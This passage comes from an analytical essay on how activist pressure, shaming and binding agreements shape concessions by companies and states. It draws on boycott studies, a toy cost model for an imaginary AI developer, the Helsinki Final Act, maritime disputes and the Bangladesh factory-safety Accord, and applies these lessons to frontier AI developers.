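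It is less clear that investors make managers give in. In the 2011 data, concessions had only a weak statistical link to a fall in share price and a stronger link to the number of newspaper reports. Managers may dislike the coverage itself, or may worry about losses that have not yet reached the share price.

Dixon and colleagues (2016), in *Social Protest and Corporate Change*, studied longer "corporate campaigns" from the 1990s and early 2000s, in which activists put pressure on a company in several ways at once. Their method identifies combinations of conditions associated with success instead of estimating each condition's average effect. Far-reaching protest helped activists when the company was highly visible and the protest was accompanied by supportive state action or heavy media scrutiny. The method cannot measure how much state action contributed, but the finding fits the OpenAI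 case, in which critics and attorneys general were active at the same time. The study also found several other routes to success and to failure, so this combination is not a general rule.

All of this evidence comes from a period when a few newspapers could hold the country's attention. In 2011 King advised admired companies to concede early. By 2017 he wondered whether the number of boycotts was diluting their effect, and he suggested that companies might do better to wait for the media to turn to other stories.

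### Answering criticism with good works

A company can also respond without mentioning the complaint. McDonnell and King compared 221 boycotted companies with 221 similar companies that had not been boycotted, matching them on size, reputation and how often they had recently publicised their good works. They counted press releases on topics such as charity, disaster relief, diversity and the environment in the six months before and after each boycott began. The average rose from 2.4 to 3.4 for the boycotted companies and fell slightly for the others.

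None of the press releases that companies issued about their good works after a boycott mentioned the boycott. Denying an accusation repeats it, whereas a story about a new scholarship fund gives journalists and customers something else to think about. Each additional press article about the boycott raised the rate of these releases by 12%. The releases were no more likely than before to announce a donation, and the donations were no larger, so the companies seem to have been publicizing more good works without doing better ones.

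Companies in the habit of publicising their good works were also more likely to respond to criticism that way, especially if the criticism was prominent. But highly ranked companies that had already done a great deal of it were less likely to add more, apparently because they felt safe. McDonnell and King call this "buffering". They measured what companies did, not whether anyone believed them, so the press releases may have been ineffective.

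King argues in Kellogg Insight that a social responsibility report can change a company even if it began as defensive public relations. The company has to collect figures for the report, and it may hire specialists or former activists who care whether it keeps its promises. Practice can then slowly catch up with stated policy, reversing the decoupling between them. This depends on the new staff having enough influence to press the company to act.

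### A model of the company's choice

The following model is only an illustration and uses invented numbers. Suppose critics demand that Northmoor, the imaginary developer from the ladder of concessions, let outsiders check its safety tests. If its audience turns against it, Northmoor will lose *L*, set here at $100 million. It has three possible responses.

A company can refuse the governance concession its critics want, but it loses an amount *L* if the audience for the criticism reacts. If the audience reacts with probability *p*, the expected cost of refusing is *pL*. For example, if *L* is $100 million and *p* is 0.4, refusing costs $40 million on average.

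A company can make a symbolic concession, such as a pledge to take testing seriously. This costs a small amount *s*, say $5 million, plus the full loss *L* if the audience sees through it, which happens with probability *q*. The expected cost is *s* + *qL*.

The company can instead make a binding concession, such as an agreement that an outside body can enforce. This ends the dispute but costs the company *b*, say $30 million, in fees, delays and lost freedom.

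The table gives expected costs in millions of dollars. In the middle column, louder protest doubles the chance of a reaction to a refusal, but nobody is better at spotting an empty pledge. In the last column, protest is no louder than at the start, but the audience is better informed.

| Response | Starting point (*p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.1) | Louder protest (*p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.1) | Better monitoring (*p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.35) |
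|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Symbolic concession | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| Binding concession | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In the starting case, Northmoor issues the pledge. Louder protest doubles the cost of refusing, but Northmoor was not going to refuse, so it still issues the pledge. Better monitoring makes the binding agreement the cheapest response once *q* exceeds (*b* − *s*)/*L*, which here is 0.25. Critics could also make the agreement the cheapest response by raising the loss *L*, but with *q* at 0.1 they would have to raise it above $250 million.

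Past a certain point, a campaign may gain more from an engineer who can read test reports than from another thousand signatures. Independent inspection, which the Bangladesh factory-safety agreements adopted, follows the same logic. Some evidence suggests that scrutiny works this way. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) describes research on companies that publish many trivial environmental figures while leaving out the important ones. Scrutiny from civil society was among the main factors that affected how much they did this.

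Monitoring is not enough without pressure. If *p* were only 0.2, refusing would cost $20 million, and with *q* at 0.35 Northmoor would refuse instead of paying $30 million for an agreement or risking a pledge that somebody might expose. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, reach a similar result with a more careful model, in which activists punish companies for publishing good environmental news and hiding the bad. More pressure from activists discourages this selective disclosure, but it also leads some companies to publish less. They point out that BP, which advertised its work on global warming, drew more anger from activists than Exxon, which openly doubted the problem. An AI company that watches a rival suffer for a broken safety promise might decide to promise less.

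The model treats *p* and *q* as independent, although a loud campaign may attract the journalists who later expose an empty pledge. It also assumes that the company loses no more by being caught than by refusing and provoking a reaction, although people may be angrier about being fooled. Most importantly, it assumes that the audience can tell a binding concession from one that the company can quietly reverse. If the audience can't, Northmoor has little reason to make a binding one.

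### How activists choose a target and a demand

In the Northmoor example the demand is fixed. David Baron and Daniel Diermeier's model lets the activist choose it, along with a reward for agreeing and a harm for refusing. The reward might be public praise or a seal of approval. The company agrees if

π(*x*₀) − π(*x*_D) ≤ *r* + *h*

where π is its profit, *x*₀ its current practice, *x*_D the practice demanded, *r* the reward and *h* the harm. In words, it agrees if the profit it gives up is no more than the reward it gains plus the harm it avoids. An activist has no reason to ask for less than it can get, so it raises the demand until the two sides are equal.

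The company in their model can only agree or refuse. Adding the symbolic option from the Northmoor model limits what an activist can ask for, because Northmoor will not accept a binding demand that costs more than its cheapest alternative. That limit starts at $15 million, the cost of the pledge, and rises to $40 million with better monitoring. Better monitoring therefore lets critics demand more and makes them more likely to get it.

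Baron and Diermeier also find that companies inclined to give way face harsher campaigns. This is because activists spend resources on a threat only if they carry it out, which they probably won't have to do against a company likely to yield. In the paper's worked example, the threatened harm is proportional to the odds that the company is the responsive kind. If the probability rises from 50% to 80%, the odds rise from 1 to 4 and the threatened harm quadruples.

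The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group, followed this logic when it chose to target Ford over climate change, even though General Motors had opposed climate action more strongly. Ford had one prominent brand to attack, and its chief executive, Bill Ford, was known to sympathise with environmental causes. The company had also promised to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25% by 2005 and then announced that it would miss the goal, which gave critics much more to use against it than if it had said nothing.

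The same theory addresses pride and precedent, which the Northmoor model leaves out. Some managers refuse on principle to yield to pressure, whatever the consequences, and Baron and Diermeier treat them as a separate type of target that rejects every demand. Precedent matters because activists learn from how a company has behaved before. A company that would rather settle may fight lawsuits and regulators to look tough, so activism can make some companies behave worse.

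If a company improves its conduct before anyone asks, an activist can treat the improvement as the new starting point and demand more, so companies that expect this have no reason to move first. The activist can avoid this problem by earning a reputation for leaving reformed companies alone, but it cannot promise that other groups will do the same.

Competitors can discourage a company from conceding or push it to concede. A company that concedes alone has higher costs than its competitors, which is a good reason to hold out. Once it has conceded, it wants them to follow. Citigroup resisted the Rainforest Action Network's campaign against the financing of environmentally damaging projects for three years before conceding. Its chief executive then offered to call the next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to make similar changes. Bank of America conceded at once,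 and JP Morgan Chase held out for a year. Companies may also change without being asked, so that activists will target someone else.

These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it. Many of them come from RAN, which was unusually good at pressuring companies. The theory is also little help in judging whether companies kept their promises, because in the model a company that agrees to a demand meets it.

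### Where AI developers differ from consumer brands

Much of this evidence concerns consumer brands, which differ from frontier AI developers in their customers, employees and owners.

According to PitchBook (2026), business customers provide 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and more than 1,000 customers each pay the company over $1 million a year. A consumer boycott would not directly affect most of that revenue. OpenAI is more exposed to public pressure, as a user revolt in 2026 showed.

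RAN had a similar difficulty with the timber company Boise Cascade, which sold wood from old-growth forests and was little known to the public, so it put pressure on the company's customers instead. The copy-shop chain Kinko's quickly pledged to stop buying old-growth products, and then the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's agreed to stop selling them. Lowe's agreed before RAN had run any advertisements against it. Facing the loss of part of its market, Boise Cascade agreed to stop logging in old-growth forests. Critics of an AI developer could likewise press a bank or hospital chain that uses its models and has a public reputation to protect. Unlike individual shoppers, a large customer can also write safety terms into its contract.

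But business customers also have other concerns, such as cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that companies were worried about how much they were spending on AI as Anthropic prepared to go public in June 2026. A customer that leaves over price puts no pressure on the developer to improve safety, and one that is satisfied with the price may tolerate a lot of bad press. Switching suppliers is also harder for a company that has built its software around a particular model than switching brands of tuna is for a shopper.

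Staff may respond more strongly to criticism of the company than the public does. Few people can build frontier models, rival companies compete to hire them, and some chose their employer for its stated mission. The State of AI describes an Anthropic employee who had joined because of the company's reputation for safety and later resigned. One resignation does not show how common this is. But advertising cannot make up for the loss of a team of researchers, and people who work inside the company are harder to fool with a symbolic concession, so *q* in the model is higher for them than for the public.

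Ownership affects how soon a company's losses from bad publicity become visible. King could measure investors' reactions because the targeted companies he studied had a share price every trading day. A private company gets a new valuation mainly when it raises money, from a small number of investors who may have known about the problem for months. Bad publicity between funding rounds therefore doesn't immediately change its valuation.

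If Anthropic listed on the stock market, public criticism could lower its share price. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a public offering. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst explains that safety failures could hurt shareholders through lawsuits, tighter regulation or a loss of trust among business customers. The analyst adds that Anthropic should have more to disclose about safety than almost any other AI company because safety is central to its brand. If King's results apply to a company like this, it would get the benefit of the doubt when criticism began, but more coverage than its rivals if the criticism continued. A falling share price would still put less pressure on Anthropic's executives than on most, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors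 and unhappy shareholders could not replace them.

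## How weak parties have held powerful states to shared rules

The Rainforest Action Network had little power over Boise Cascade, so it pressured the shops that bought the company's timber. People living under repressive governments have long used a similar strategy across borders. They cannot vote their rulers out or sue them before an independent judge, but campaigners can sometimes persuade foreign governments to withhold aid, trade or diplomatic respect.

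### The boomerang

Keck and Sikkink named this pattern the *boomerang* in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). A group that its own government ignores or silences sends information abroad, usually names, dates and testimony. Foreign campaigners publish it and take it to their own governments or to international organisations, which then press the first government with more power than the group had alone.

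The foreign allies have leverage because they control something the target wants, while the local group provides evidence and has the right to speak for the people affected. If the target has already endorsed the principle at stake, the network can also publicise the gap between the target's words and its conduct, which Keck and Sikkink call "accountability politics".

The boomerang fails if any of these steps fails. The group may be unable to get its information out, or foreign campaigners may be busy elsewhere. Hafner-Burton, in *Sticks and Stones* (2008), observes that Uganda and North Korea drew far less international publicity than Cuba, China, South Africa or Turkey, although the abuses in Uganda and North Korea were more severe. A foreign government may also value its relationship with the target more than the principle.

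*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes international organisations that run into an obstacle in international policy, start a campaign themselves and only then involve local activists. The target of such a campaign can more easily reply that foreigners invented the grievance.

### The spiral model

The boomerang describes a single round of pressure. In 1999 Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink extended it into a *spiral model* of how a government changes over many rounds. Risse and Ropp summarise its five phases in *Introduction and overview*.

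In the first phase, *repression*, the government controls information so well that outsiders have little evidence against it. This phase can last for decades. Once foreign campaigners have enough evidence to accuse it, the government moves to *denial*, rejecting the charge and usually also the outsiders' right to make it. Risse and Ropp count this as progress because a government that argues back is engaging with its critics.

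The next phase is *tactical concessions*. The government frees a few prisoners, tolerates some protests or signs a treaty, mainly to quiet its critics. It thinks it is conceding little, but these steps make it easier for domestic groups to organise. This is the most dangerous phase, because a government that sees opposition growing may either concede more or crack down hard.

In the fourth phase, the norm gains *prescriptive status*. The government ratifies treaties, changes its laws, sets up bodies to hear complaints and refers to human rights in its routine business. What happens in police stations may still not match these commitments. Practice consistently follows the rules only in the last phase, *rule-consistent behaviour*.

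The model's original evidence came from case studies. Chile, South Africa, the Philippines, Poland and Czechoslovakia were the successes, and Guatemala, Kenya, Uganda, Morocco, Tunisia and Indonesia were the harder cases. Risse and Ropp later conceded that the model did not explain well how governments move from commitment to compliance. It assumed that governments control what happens on their territory and so can comply if they choose to. It also left out powerful states such as the United States and China.

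*The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, 2013) proposes several conditions that make states more likely to comply with their human rights commitments. Democracies should comply more readily than autocracies, as should states that can enforce their own decisions. Compliance should also be easier when the people who make a commitment control those who have to carry it out. Finally, states should be more likely to comply if they are *materially vulnerable*, meaning they depend on others for money, trade or protection, or *socially vulnerable*, meaning they want to be respected members of some group.

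### The Helsinki Final Act

Thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. The Soviet government mainly wanted the others to accept the borders left by the Second World War. In return it agreed to a list of principles, the seventh of which was respect for human rights. The Final Act was a political declaration that no court could enforce. Soviet leaders seem to have thought the human rights language harmless, and their newspapers printed the whole text.

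Soviet citizens could now quote a promise that their own government had published. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to record how well the Soviet Union kept it. They collected reports on political prisoners, religious believers and people refused permission to emigrate, and passed them to Western journalists and embassies. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77, a manifesto of January 1977, also cited the Helsinki Final Act and asked only that the government keep its own commitments.

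Their foreign allies had reason to press the Soviet government and regular occasions to do so. Millicent Fenwick, a member of the US Congress, met dissidents in the Soviet Union days after the signing and then proposed a commission to monitor compliance with the Final Act. Congress created it in June 1976. The signatories had also agreed to hold regular review meetings, starting in Belgrade in 1977, where the Soviet government had to face other governments' questions about its prisoners.

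For the first decade, the Soviet government responded mainly by imprisoning the monitors. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp followed by five of internal exile. By September 1982, so few members of the Moscow group were still free that they dissolved it. At that point, the boomerang strategy looked like a disaster for the activists who had used it.

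Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, began to release political prisoners in large numbers in 1987. The Soviet economy was failing and he wanted trade and arms control, so he had reasons to improve relations with the West regardless of the Helsinki commitments. But one episode is hard to explain without the human rights norm. The Soviet government asked to host a human rights conference in Moscow as part of the Helsinki process, and Western governments withheld their agreement until it had freed more prisoners, allowed more emigration and stopped jamming foreign radio stations. The conference gave them leverage only because Soviet leaders had come to want their country recognized as one that respected human rights.

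The promise also helped the monitors survive as a movement. Václav Havel, one of Charter 77's first spokesmen, was president of Czechoslovakia by the end of 1989. Romania's government had also signed the Final Act, but it faced much less organised dissent before a violent revolution overthrew it that December. The Final Act helped where people could organise around it, but signing it did not guarantee that an organised opposition would form.

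### Australia and Timor-Leste

Unlike the Final Act, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, concluded in 1982, gives its members a right to bring a case, because they accept compulsory procedures for settling disputes. It also gives each coastal state an *exclusive economic zone* of up to 200 nautical miles, in which it alone may fish and drill. A member can exempt disputes over sea boundaries from courts and arbitration, but it may then have to go through *compulsory conciliation*, in which a panel hears both sides and writes a report. The two governments must negotiate on the basis of the report, but neither has to accept it.

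Timor-Leste, a poor country of little more than a million people, became independent in May 2002. Two months earlier, Australia had excluded disputes over its sea boundaries from the binding jurisdiction of international courts. Rich oil and gas fields lay between the two countries. Timor-Leste wanted a boundary midway between their coasts, which is where modern courts usually begin. Australia claimed the seabed much further north, up to a deep trough near Timor. In 2006 the two governments agreed to share equally the revenue from Greater Sunrise, the largest undeveloped field, and to put their boundary claims aside for fifty years.

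Timor-Leste later accused Australian intelligence officers of bugging its cabinet office during the negotiations, and in 2013 it began an arbitration to have the 2006 treaty declared void. In April 2016 it started the first compulsory conciliation in the convention's history. Australia objected that the 2006 treaty ruled out conciliation. The panel rejected the objection in September, and from then on Australia took part in earnest. Within months, Australia had accepted the end of the 2006 treaty and Timor-Leste had dropped its arbitration claims.

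Part of the audience for Timor-Leste's case was in Australia. The opposition Labor Party promised in February 2016 that it would let an international court decide the boundary if talks failed, and many Australians sympathised with Timor-Leste, whose people had helped Australian soldiers in the Second World War. Australia also wanted other governments to take its statements about international law seriously. When its foreign minister, Julie Bishop, called on China in July 2016 to respect the ruling that the Philippines had just won against it, Timor-Leste's supporters could ask why Australia kept its own boundary out of court.

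Australia had a modest amount to lose. The petroleum revenue was small for an economy of its size, and Australian officials worried more that a midway line would encourage Indonesia to reopen a 1972 seabed boundary that favoured Australia. Australia also had reasons to settle, because the oil companies wanted legal certainty before investing in Greater Sunrise and it did not want a bankrupt neighbour.

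In March 2018 Australia and Timor-Leste signed a treaty that drew much of their boundary along the midway line. The area they had previously shared went to Timor-Leste. Timor-Leste had claimed all of the Greater Sunrise gas field and got only part of it, but its share of the revenue rose to 70% if a pipeline brings the gas to Timor-Leste, or 80% if it goes to Australia. The treaty bound Australia to these concessions when it came into force in August 2019, but it did not return any of the money Australia had already earned from the disputed seabed. Disagreements over the pipeline's route then delayed Greater Sunrise, which was still producing nothing in 2025.

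### China and the Philippines

The Philippines and China had both joined the convention too. In 2012 Chinese ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 nautical miles from the main Philippine island, and in January 2013 the Philippines began arbitration against China. It asked what rights to the surrounding waters any owner of the South China Sea's reefs and islands could have, and whether China's claim to historic rights over most of that sea was compatible with the convention. It did not ask for a boundary, because China had exempted boundary disputes from compulsory arbitration in 2006, or ask who owned the reefs and islands, because the convention does not cover ownership.

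China refused to take part, arguing that the case was really about ownership and boundaries. The tribunal went ahead without it and ruled in July 2016 that China's claim to historic rights over the sea's resources had no legal basis. It also found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef, which lay within the Philippine zone. The award was final and legally binding, but China declared it "null and void".

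Pressure from other Southeast Asian governments would have helped the Philippines most, because China wanted their friendship. But their regional association, ASEAN, works by consensus, and its foreign ministers left the award out of their joint statement that month after Cambodia objected. The United States, which had never joined the convention itself, told China to comply. Even the Philippines stopped pressing its case, because Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president twelve days before the ruling, set the ruling aside in the hope of Chinese investment.

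China's leaders had much more at stake than Australia's. They had built military outposts on the disputed reefs, and an important shipping route runs past them. They had also taught their citizens for decades that these waters were Chinese, so obeying the tribunal would have looked like surrender.

Little of what the award required happened at sea. Filipino fishermen returned to the edges of Scarborough Shoal in late 2016, but after Duterte visited Beijing, which suggests that bargaining secured their return. China kept its outposts, including the one on Mischief Reef. The next president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, began to cite the award again and publish footage of confrontations. Chinese coast guard ships meanwhile fired water cannon at Philippine boats, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb in a clash in June 2024. In September 2025 China announced a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal.

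### What the two disputes can show

The Philippines won a legally binding arbitral award, but it did not lead to a boundary as the advisory conciliation report did, because no enforcer could make China obey. For the same reason, the award was not a binding concession. Accepting the same convention was also not enough to create a fully shared norm. China maintained that its historic rights were older than the convention and survived it. Any target that can't deny having signed an agreement can reinterpret it in a similar way.

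These two disputes don't show that conciliation works better than arbitration. Australia is a democracy, had less at stake than China, cared about its reputation for obeying the law, and faced an embarrassing spying case at the time. Any of these might explain the result. The conditions that Risse and his colleagues list predict both outcomes, but with only two disputes that differ in so many ways, several other theories would predict them as well. Nobody knows whether Australia would have ignored an arbitration ruling against it, or whether China would have accepted any proposal from a conciliation panel.

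The cases are better evidence of what conciliation does once the stronger side has agreed to take part. Conciliation let Australia settle without a court ruling that it had broken the law, and the panel could deal with pipelines and revenue, which a judge drawing a boundary could not. That is an advantage when the target wants to end the dispute without embarrassment.

### Does shaming states work in general?

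Hafner-Burton tested the question on 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. She measured publicity using Amnesty International's press releases and reports, articles on human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at *political terror* (killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment) and political rights such as fair elections in the following year. She controlled for each country's earlier record, wealth, population, wars and form of government.

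Government terror did not fall after publicity about abuses. Criticism from Amnesty was followed by slightly more terror, and criticism from more of the three sources was followed by more torture and disappearances. Political rights tended to improve, but in the simplest models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. It was clearer in some other models, including one that looked three years ahead. Democracies and countries that had ratified the relevant treaties responded no better than other governments, which counts against the idea that signing a treaty makes a government easier to shame.

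Hafner-Burton gives two explanations. First, some rulers can't stop the abuses. A president can call an election by decree but may not control the militias and prison guards who carry out torture. Second, some rulers give their critics a visible reform and then deliberately use violence to cancel its effects. Under international pressure in the 1990s, Nigeria's military ruler Sani Abacha held local elections while his forces terrorised citizens to keep them from voting, so a campaign that measured progress by counting elections would have wrongly recorded a success.

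She cautions that publicity may go to countries where abuses are already getting worse, and that a government that tortures more after criticism might have tortured even more without it. The statistics are therefore stronger evidence that publicity doesn't reliably stop violence than that it causes violence.

As the boomerang model predicts, publicity from human rights groups seems to work better when combined with other pressure. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* reports a statistical study in which criticism by these groups alone did not improve a government's conduct. Conduct did improve when human rights groups were also active inside the country, or when other governments, international organisations or foreign individuals joined in the criticism, and it improved more when both were true.

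### Who does the criticising

*The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) examines which foreign governments a criticized state listens to. It uses data on about 41,000 recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review, in which each UN member in turn receives recommendations from the others about its human rights record and must publicly declare which ones it accepts.

Governments criticized their friends less harshly, but were more likely to accept recommendations from them. If the critic's UN voting record was one standard deviation closer to the target's, the target was 6 percentage points more likely to accept the recommendation. For the most demanding recommendations, the increase was 8 points. These comparisons control for the topic and severity of each recommendation, though friends may also know better which demands the target can accept.

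The content of a recommendation mattered more than who made it. Target governments were 28 percentage points less likely to accept the most demanding recommendations than the mildest ones. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, and Terman and Voeten did not measure whether governments changed their conduct afterwards. Hafner-Burton's results do concern that later conduct.

Rochelle Terman, a political scientist, has also studied why some targets do the opposite of what their critics demand. She argues that leaders answer to an audience at home, and people resent instructions from foreigners. She told the University of Chicago that leaders gain from resisting such pressure and lose legitimacy if they give in. Criticism from a rival is the easiest to defy, because there is no friendship to lose and the rival's motives look suspect. Rivals still do most of the criticising. In an essay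 for Public Seminar, Terman points out that they may benefit even when their criticism fails, by pleasing their own voters or lowering the target's standing.

Terman's best-known example is Uganda. A bill introduced in 2009 proposed harsh punishments for homosexuality, including death in some versions. Western governments condemned it and threatened to cut aid, and Ugandan politicians turned it into a test of national independence. President Yoweri Museveni, who seems to have preferred a milder solution, signed a version in February 2014. In a review of Terman's book *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Keen (2025) quotes her citing a Ugandan journalist who thought Museveni signed because President Obama had threatened him in public. This is one observer's opinion, and the bill had plenty of support in Uganda before foreigners noticed it. Uganda's constitutional court struck the law down that August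 because too few members of parliament had been present for the vote, but parliament passed a new one in 2023.

Terman's survey experiments are firmer evidence. Americans generally approved of international human rights criticism unless the United States was the target. Criticism of their own country made them less willing to campaign for the norm in question, even though the United States is a democracy with a long tradition of criticising others.

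In *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview published by Stanford's CISAC, Terman says that whether shaming works depends on whether the target shares the norm and values its relationship with the critic. Uganda's government had never accepted the norm that its critics invoked, so it had no promise to break. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, similarly expects anger and resistance when outsiders seem to condemn a society's customs. Orlov's group avoided both problems because its members were Soviet citizens quoting a text that their government had signed.

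But silence can also do harm. Keen, who agrees with much of Terman's argument, studied the famine in Sudan in the late 1980s and found that foreign governments' reluctance to criticise did great damage. Public exposure, when it finally came, helped to end the famine.

### From states to companies

Pressure on companies, much like pressure on states, requires a shared norm and a critic whom the target values. A complaint from a developer's own researchers or a large customer should carry more weight than the same complaint from a competitor.

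Capacity also matters, though in a different way. A chief executive controls a company more completely than most presidents control a country, and can order staff to publish a test report quickly. But nobody can yet guarantee how an AI model will behave in every conversation. Northmoor could keep a promise to test its models or delay a release, but it could sincerely promise that no user will ever get dangerous advice and still fail. Challengers who press for guarantees about model behavior may easily get promises that mean little.

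Defiance is harder for a company, which has no nation to rally. Its customers rarely feel insulted on its behalf, and many of its investors would rather settle than fight over a principle. A popular founder with loyal staff and enough votes to outvote the other shareholders comes closest to Museveni's position.

The largest difference between states and companies is that a company can be sued at home. China could ignore the tribunal because no higher authority could make it comply. A court can freeze a company's bank accounts, fine it or forbid a transaction, and a company that wants to keep trading there has to obey. A challenger with a good legal claim, or with an ally such as an attorney general, therefore has a means of enforcement that the Philippines lacked.

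Companies can also do things that states cannot. They can move, as Tesla did in 2024 when it shifted its legal home from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware judge had struck down Elon Musk's pay package. They can be bought by an owner who never made the promise and has no reputation for keeping it. A pledge on a website will not bind the new owner, though a contract may. And they can lobby to have a US state's rules repealed, or ask Congress to override them, whereas China had no legislature above it to ask for a different law of the sea.

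An ally is most useful if it has power over something the company cannot take with it. A company can move its headquarters out of a state in a few months, but moving does not by itself release assets it already holds for a charitable purpose.

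## What makes a concession binding: lessons from other industries

Clothing brands can leave a country more easily than most companies can leave a US state, because they seldom own the factories that make their clothes and can place next season's orders elsewhere. On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people, most of them garment workers. No attorney general had power over the foreign brands, so the unions that wanted safer factories asked the brands to sign a contract.

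About 200 brands eventually signed the contract, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. A group of mostly North American companies, among them Walmart and Gap, refused and started their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The two programmes ran side by side for five years, allowing a comparison between a binding concession and one that companies controlled.

### What the voluntary codes missed

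Brands had promised decent factories since the early 1990s, when Levi Strauss and then Nike wrote codes of conduct for their suppliers. A code typically required a factory to obey labour law, pay legal wages and keep its fire exits clear. An auditing firm then visited for a day or two, often by appointment, and sent a confidential report to whoever paid for it. On the ladder of concessions, such a code is a policy the company can change, and the company also controls the audits.

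Auditors who visited factories inside Rana Plaza checked working conditions but not whether the building could carry its upper floors, some of which the owner had added illegally. Cracks opened in the walls the day before the collapse, but managers ordered people back to work. The inspection of the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, did cover fire safety, and in August 2012 the auditors certified the factory under SA8000, a respected labour standard. Three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked doors.

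Even a correct audit finding could fail to protect workers. In 2011 an auditor working for Walmart rated Tazreen Fashions, another factory near Dhaka, as high-risk. Walmart later said that it had stopped approving the factory and that a supplier had used it without permission. But nobody had to tell the workers about the rating or fix the building, and a fire killed at least 112 people there in November 2012.

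### The Accord and the Alliance, clause by clause

Unions and labour groups had drafted an agreement before Rana Plaza collapsed. Their March 2012 memorandum needed four companies to sign before it took effect, but only the American clothing group PVH and the German retailer Tchibo did. Three weeks after the collapse, H&M and dozens of others accepted a stronger version. The disaster created the pressure, but the brands might have signed something much weaker if the unions had still been working out what to ask for.

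| Clause | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | About 200 mostly European brands, two global union federations and Bangladeshi unions, with labour groups as witnesses | Nearly 30 mostly North American brands and retailers |
| Duties of each brand | Make all its suppliers accept inspection and repairs, drop those that refuse, and agree prices that let them afford the work | Help pay for the programme, share inspection results and drop suppliers that refuse repairs |
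| Inspections | Engineers under an independent chief inspector, whom a committee of brands and unions appointed | Engineering firms that the Alliance approved |
| Publication | A report and repair plan for each factory, within six weeks | Factory lists and progress reports, on terms the Alliance set |
| Money | Up to $500,000 a year from each brand, depending on how much it bought | Up to $1 million a year from each brand, plus low-cost loans to factories |
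| Who can bring a claim | Any party, including a union, first before the joint committee and then in binding arbitration | Only the Alliance and its members |
| Duration | Five years | Five years |

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* committed the brands to "finance and implement" the programme. It also limited their ability to leave by requiring them to keep their orders from the inspected factories at roughly the old level for the first two years, provided that the business remained commercially viable. If a brand lost in arbitration, the unions could ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award.

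The American companies objected mainly to court enforcement. Gap said in May 2013 that it was ready to sign the contract if the brands changed the clause on disputes, and retailers feared that American lawyers would use the contract to bring large claims over accidents in factories the retailers did not own. Walmart argued that it could inspect its suppliers faster on its own. The Alliance's supporters could also point to its fire safety training, which reached nearly 1.6 million workers according to Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete*.

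NYU Stern (2017) lists governments, campaign groups and trade unions among the Alliance's founders, but only companies signed its members' agreement. A union could therefore advise the Alliance but could not take Walmart to arbitration. Critics quoted in International Business Times' *Bangladesh Garment Factories* said an early Alliance report lacked specifics.

### What happened in the factories

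By October 2014 the Accord's engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. When the Accord's first term ended in 2018, the factories had fixed roughly 85% of the problems from the first inspections, but the hardest repairs lagged behind. Hepburn, in a thesis that used the Accord's data, found that factories had made good progress on wiring and fire safety but that about half of the structural problems remained as the term neared its end. Many of those repairs were more than two years late.

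The Alliance reported a better figure. Its factories had corrected 93% of their faults, and 428 had finished their repairs, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). But the Alliance had also dropped 178 factories for making too little progress. If the 93% covers only the factories that remained, dropping the slowest ones raised the figure without necessarily making their workers any safer.

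These figures do not show that the binding programme repaired buildings faster. The Accord covered more than twice as many factories as the Alliance, and both programmes threatened suppliers with losing their customers. The Alliance was also unusual for a voluntary scheme because journalists and unions kept comparing it with the Accord. Without a binding rival, its members might have done less. The older codes are better evidence of what companies do without that comparison.

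*Binding Power* (Anner 2018) describes the gains in building safety as dramatic and credits them largely to the Accord, which placed obligations on global firms that voluntary schemes did not. It also finds that union growth had stalled. The Accord seems to have achieved most where it set out a specific duty. A later experiment by the economist Laura Boudreau suggests that pressure from buyers can also work without a union contract. The Alliance pushed a randomly chosen subset of 84 factories to run the worker safety committees that Bangladeshi law already required. These factories complied better and became slightly safer, with no sign of lower wages or employment, although the improvement came mainly from those that were already well managed.

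NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* concluded that the two programmes had improved many factories but were not "panaceas". They had no leverage over factories that sold only to brands outside both programmes.

### The unions test the contract

IndustriALL and UNI, the two global union federations in the Accord, brought its first arbitration cases in July and October 2016. According to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*, they accused two brands of failing to make factories repair hazards on time and to ensure that the factories could afford the repairs. A tribunal in The Hague unanimously allowed both cases to proceed.

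The first brand settled in December 2017 and the second in January 2018. The second agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. That is about $13,000 a factory, far less than a major structural repair costs. The tribunal never ruled on whether either brand had broken the contract, so nobody learned exactly how much a brand had to do to make repairs affordable. The process also took about a year and a half, while people kept working in the buildings.

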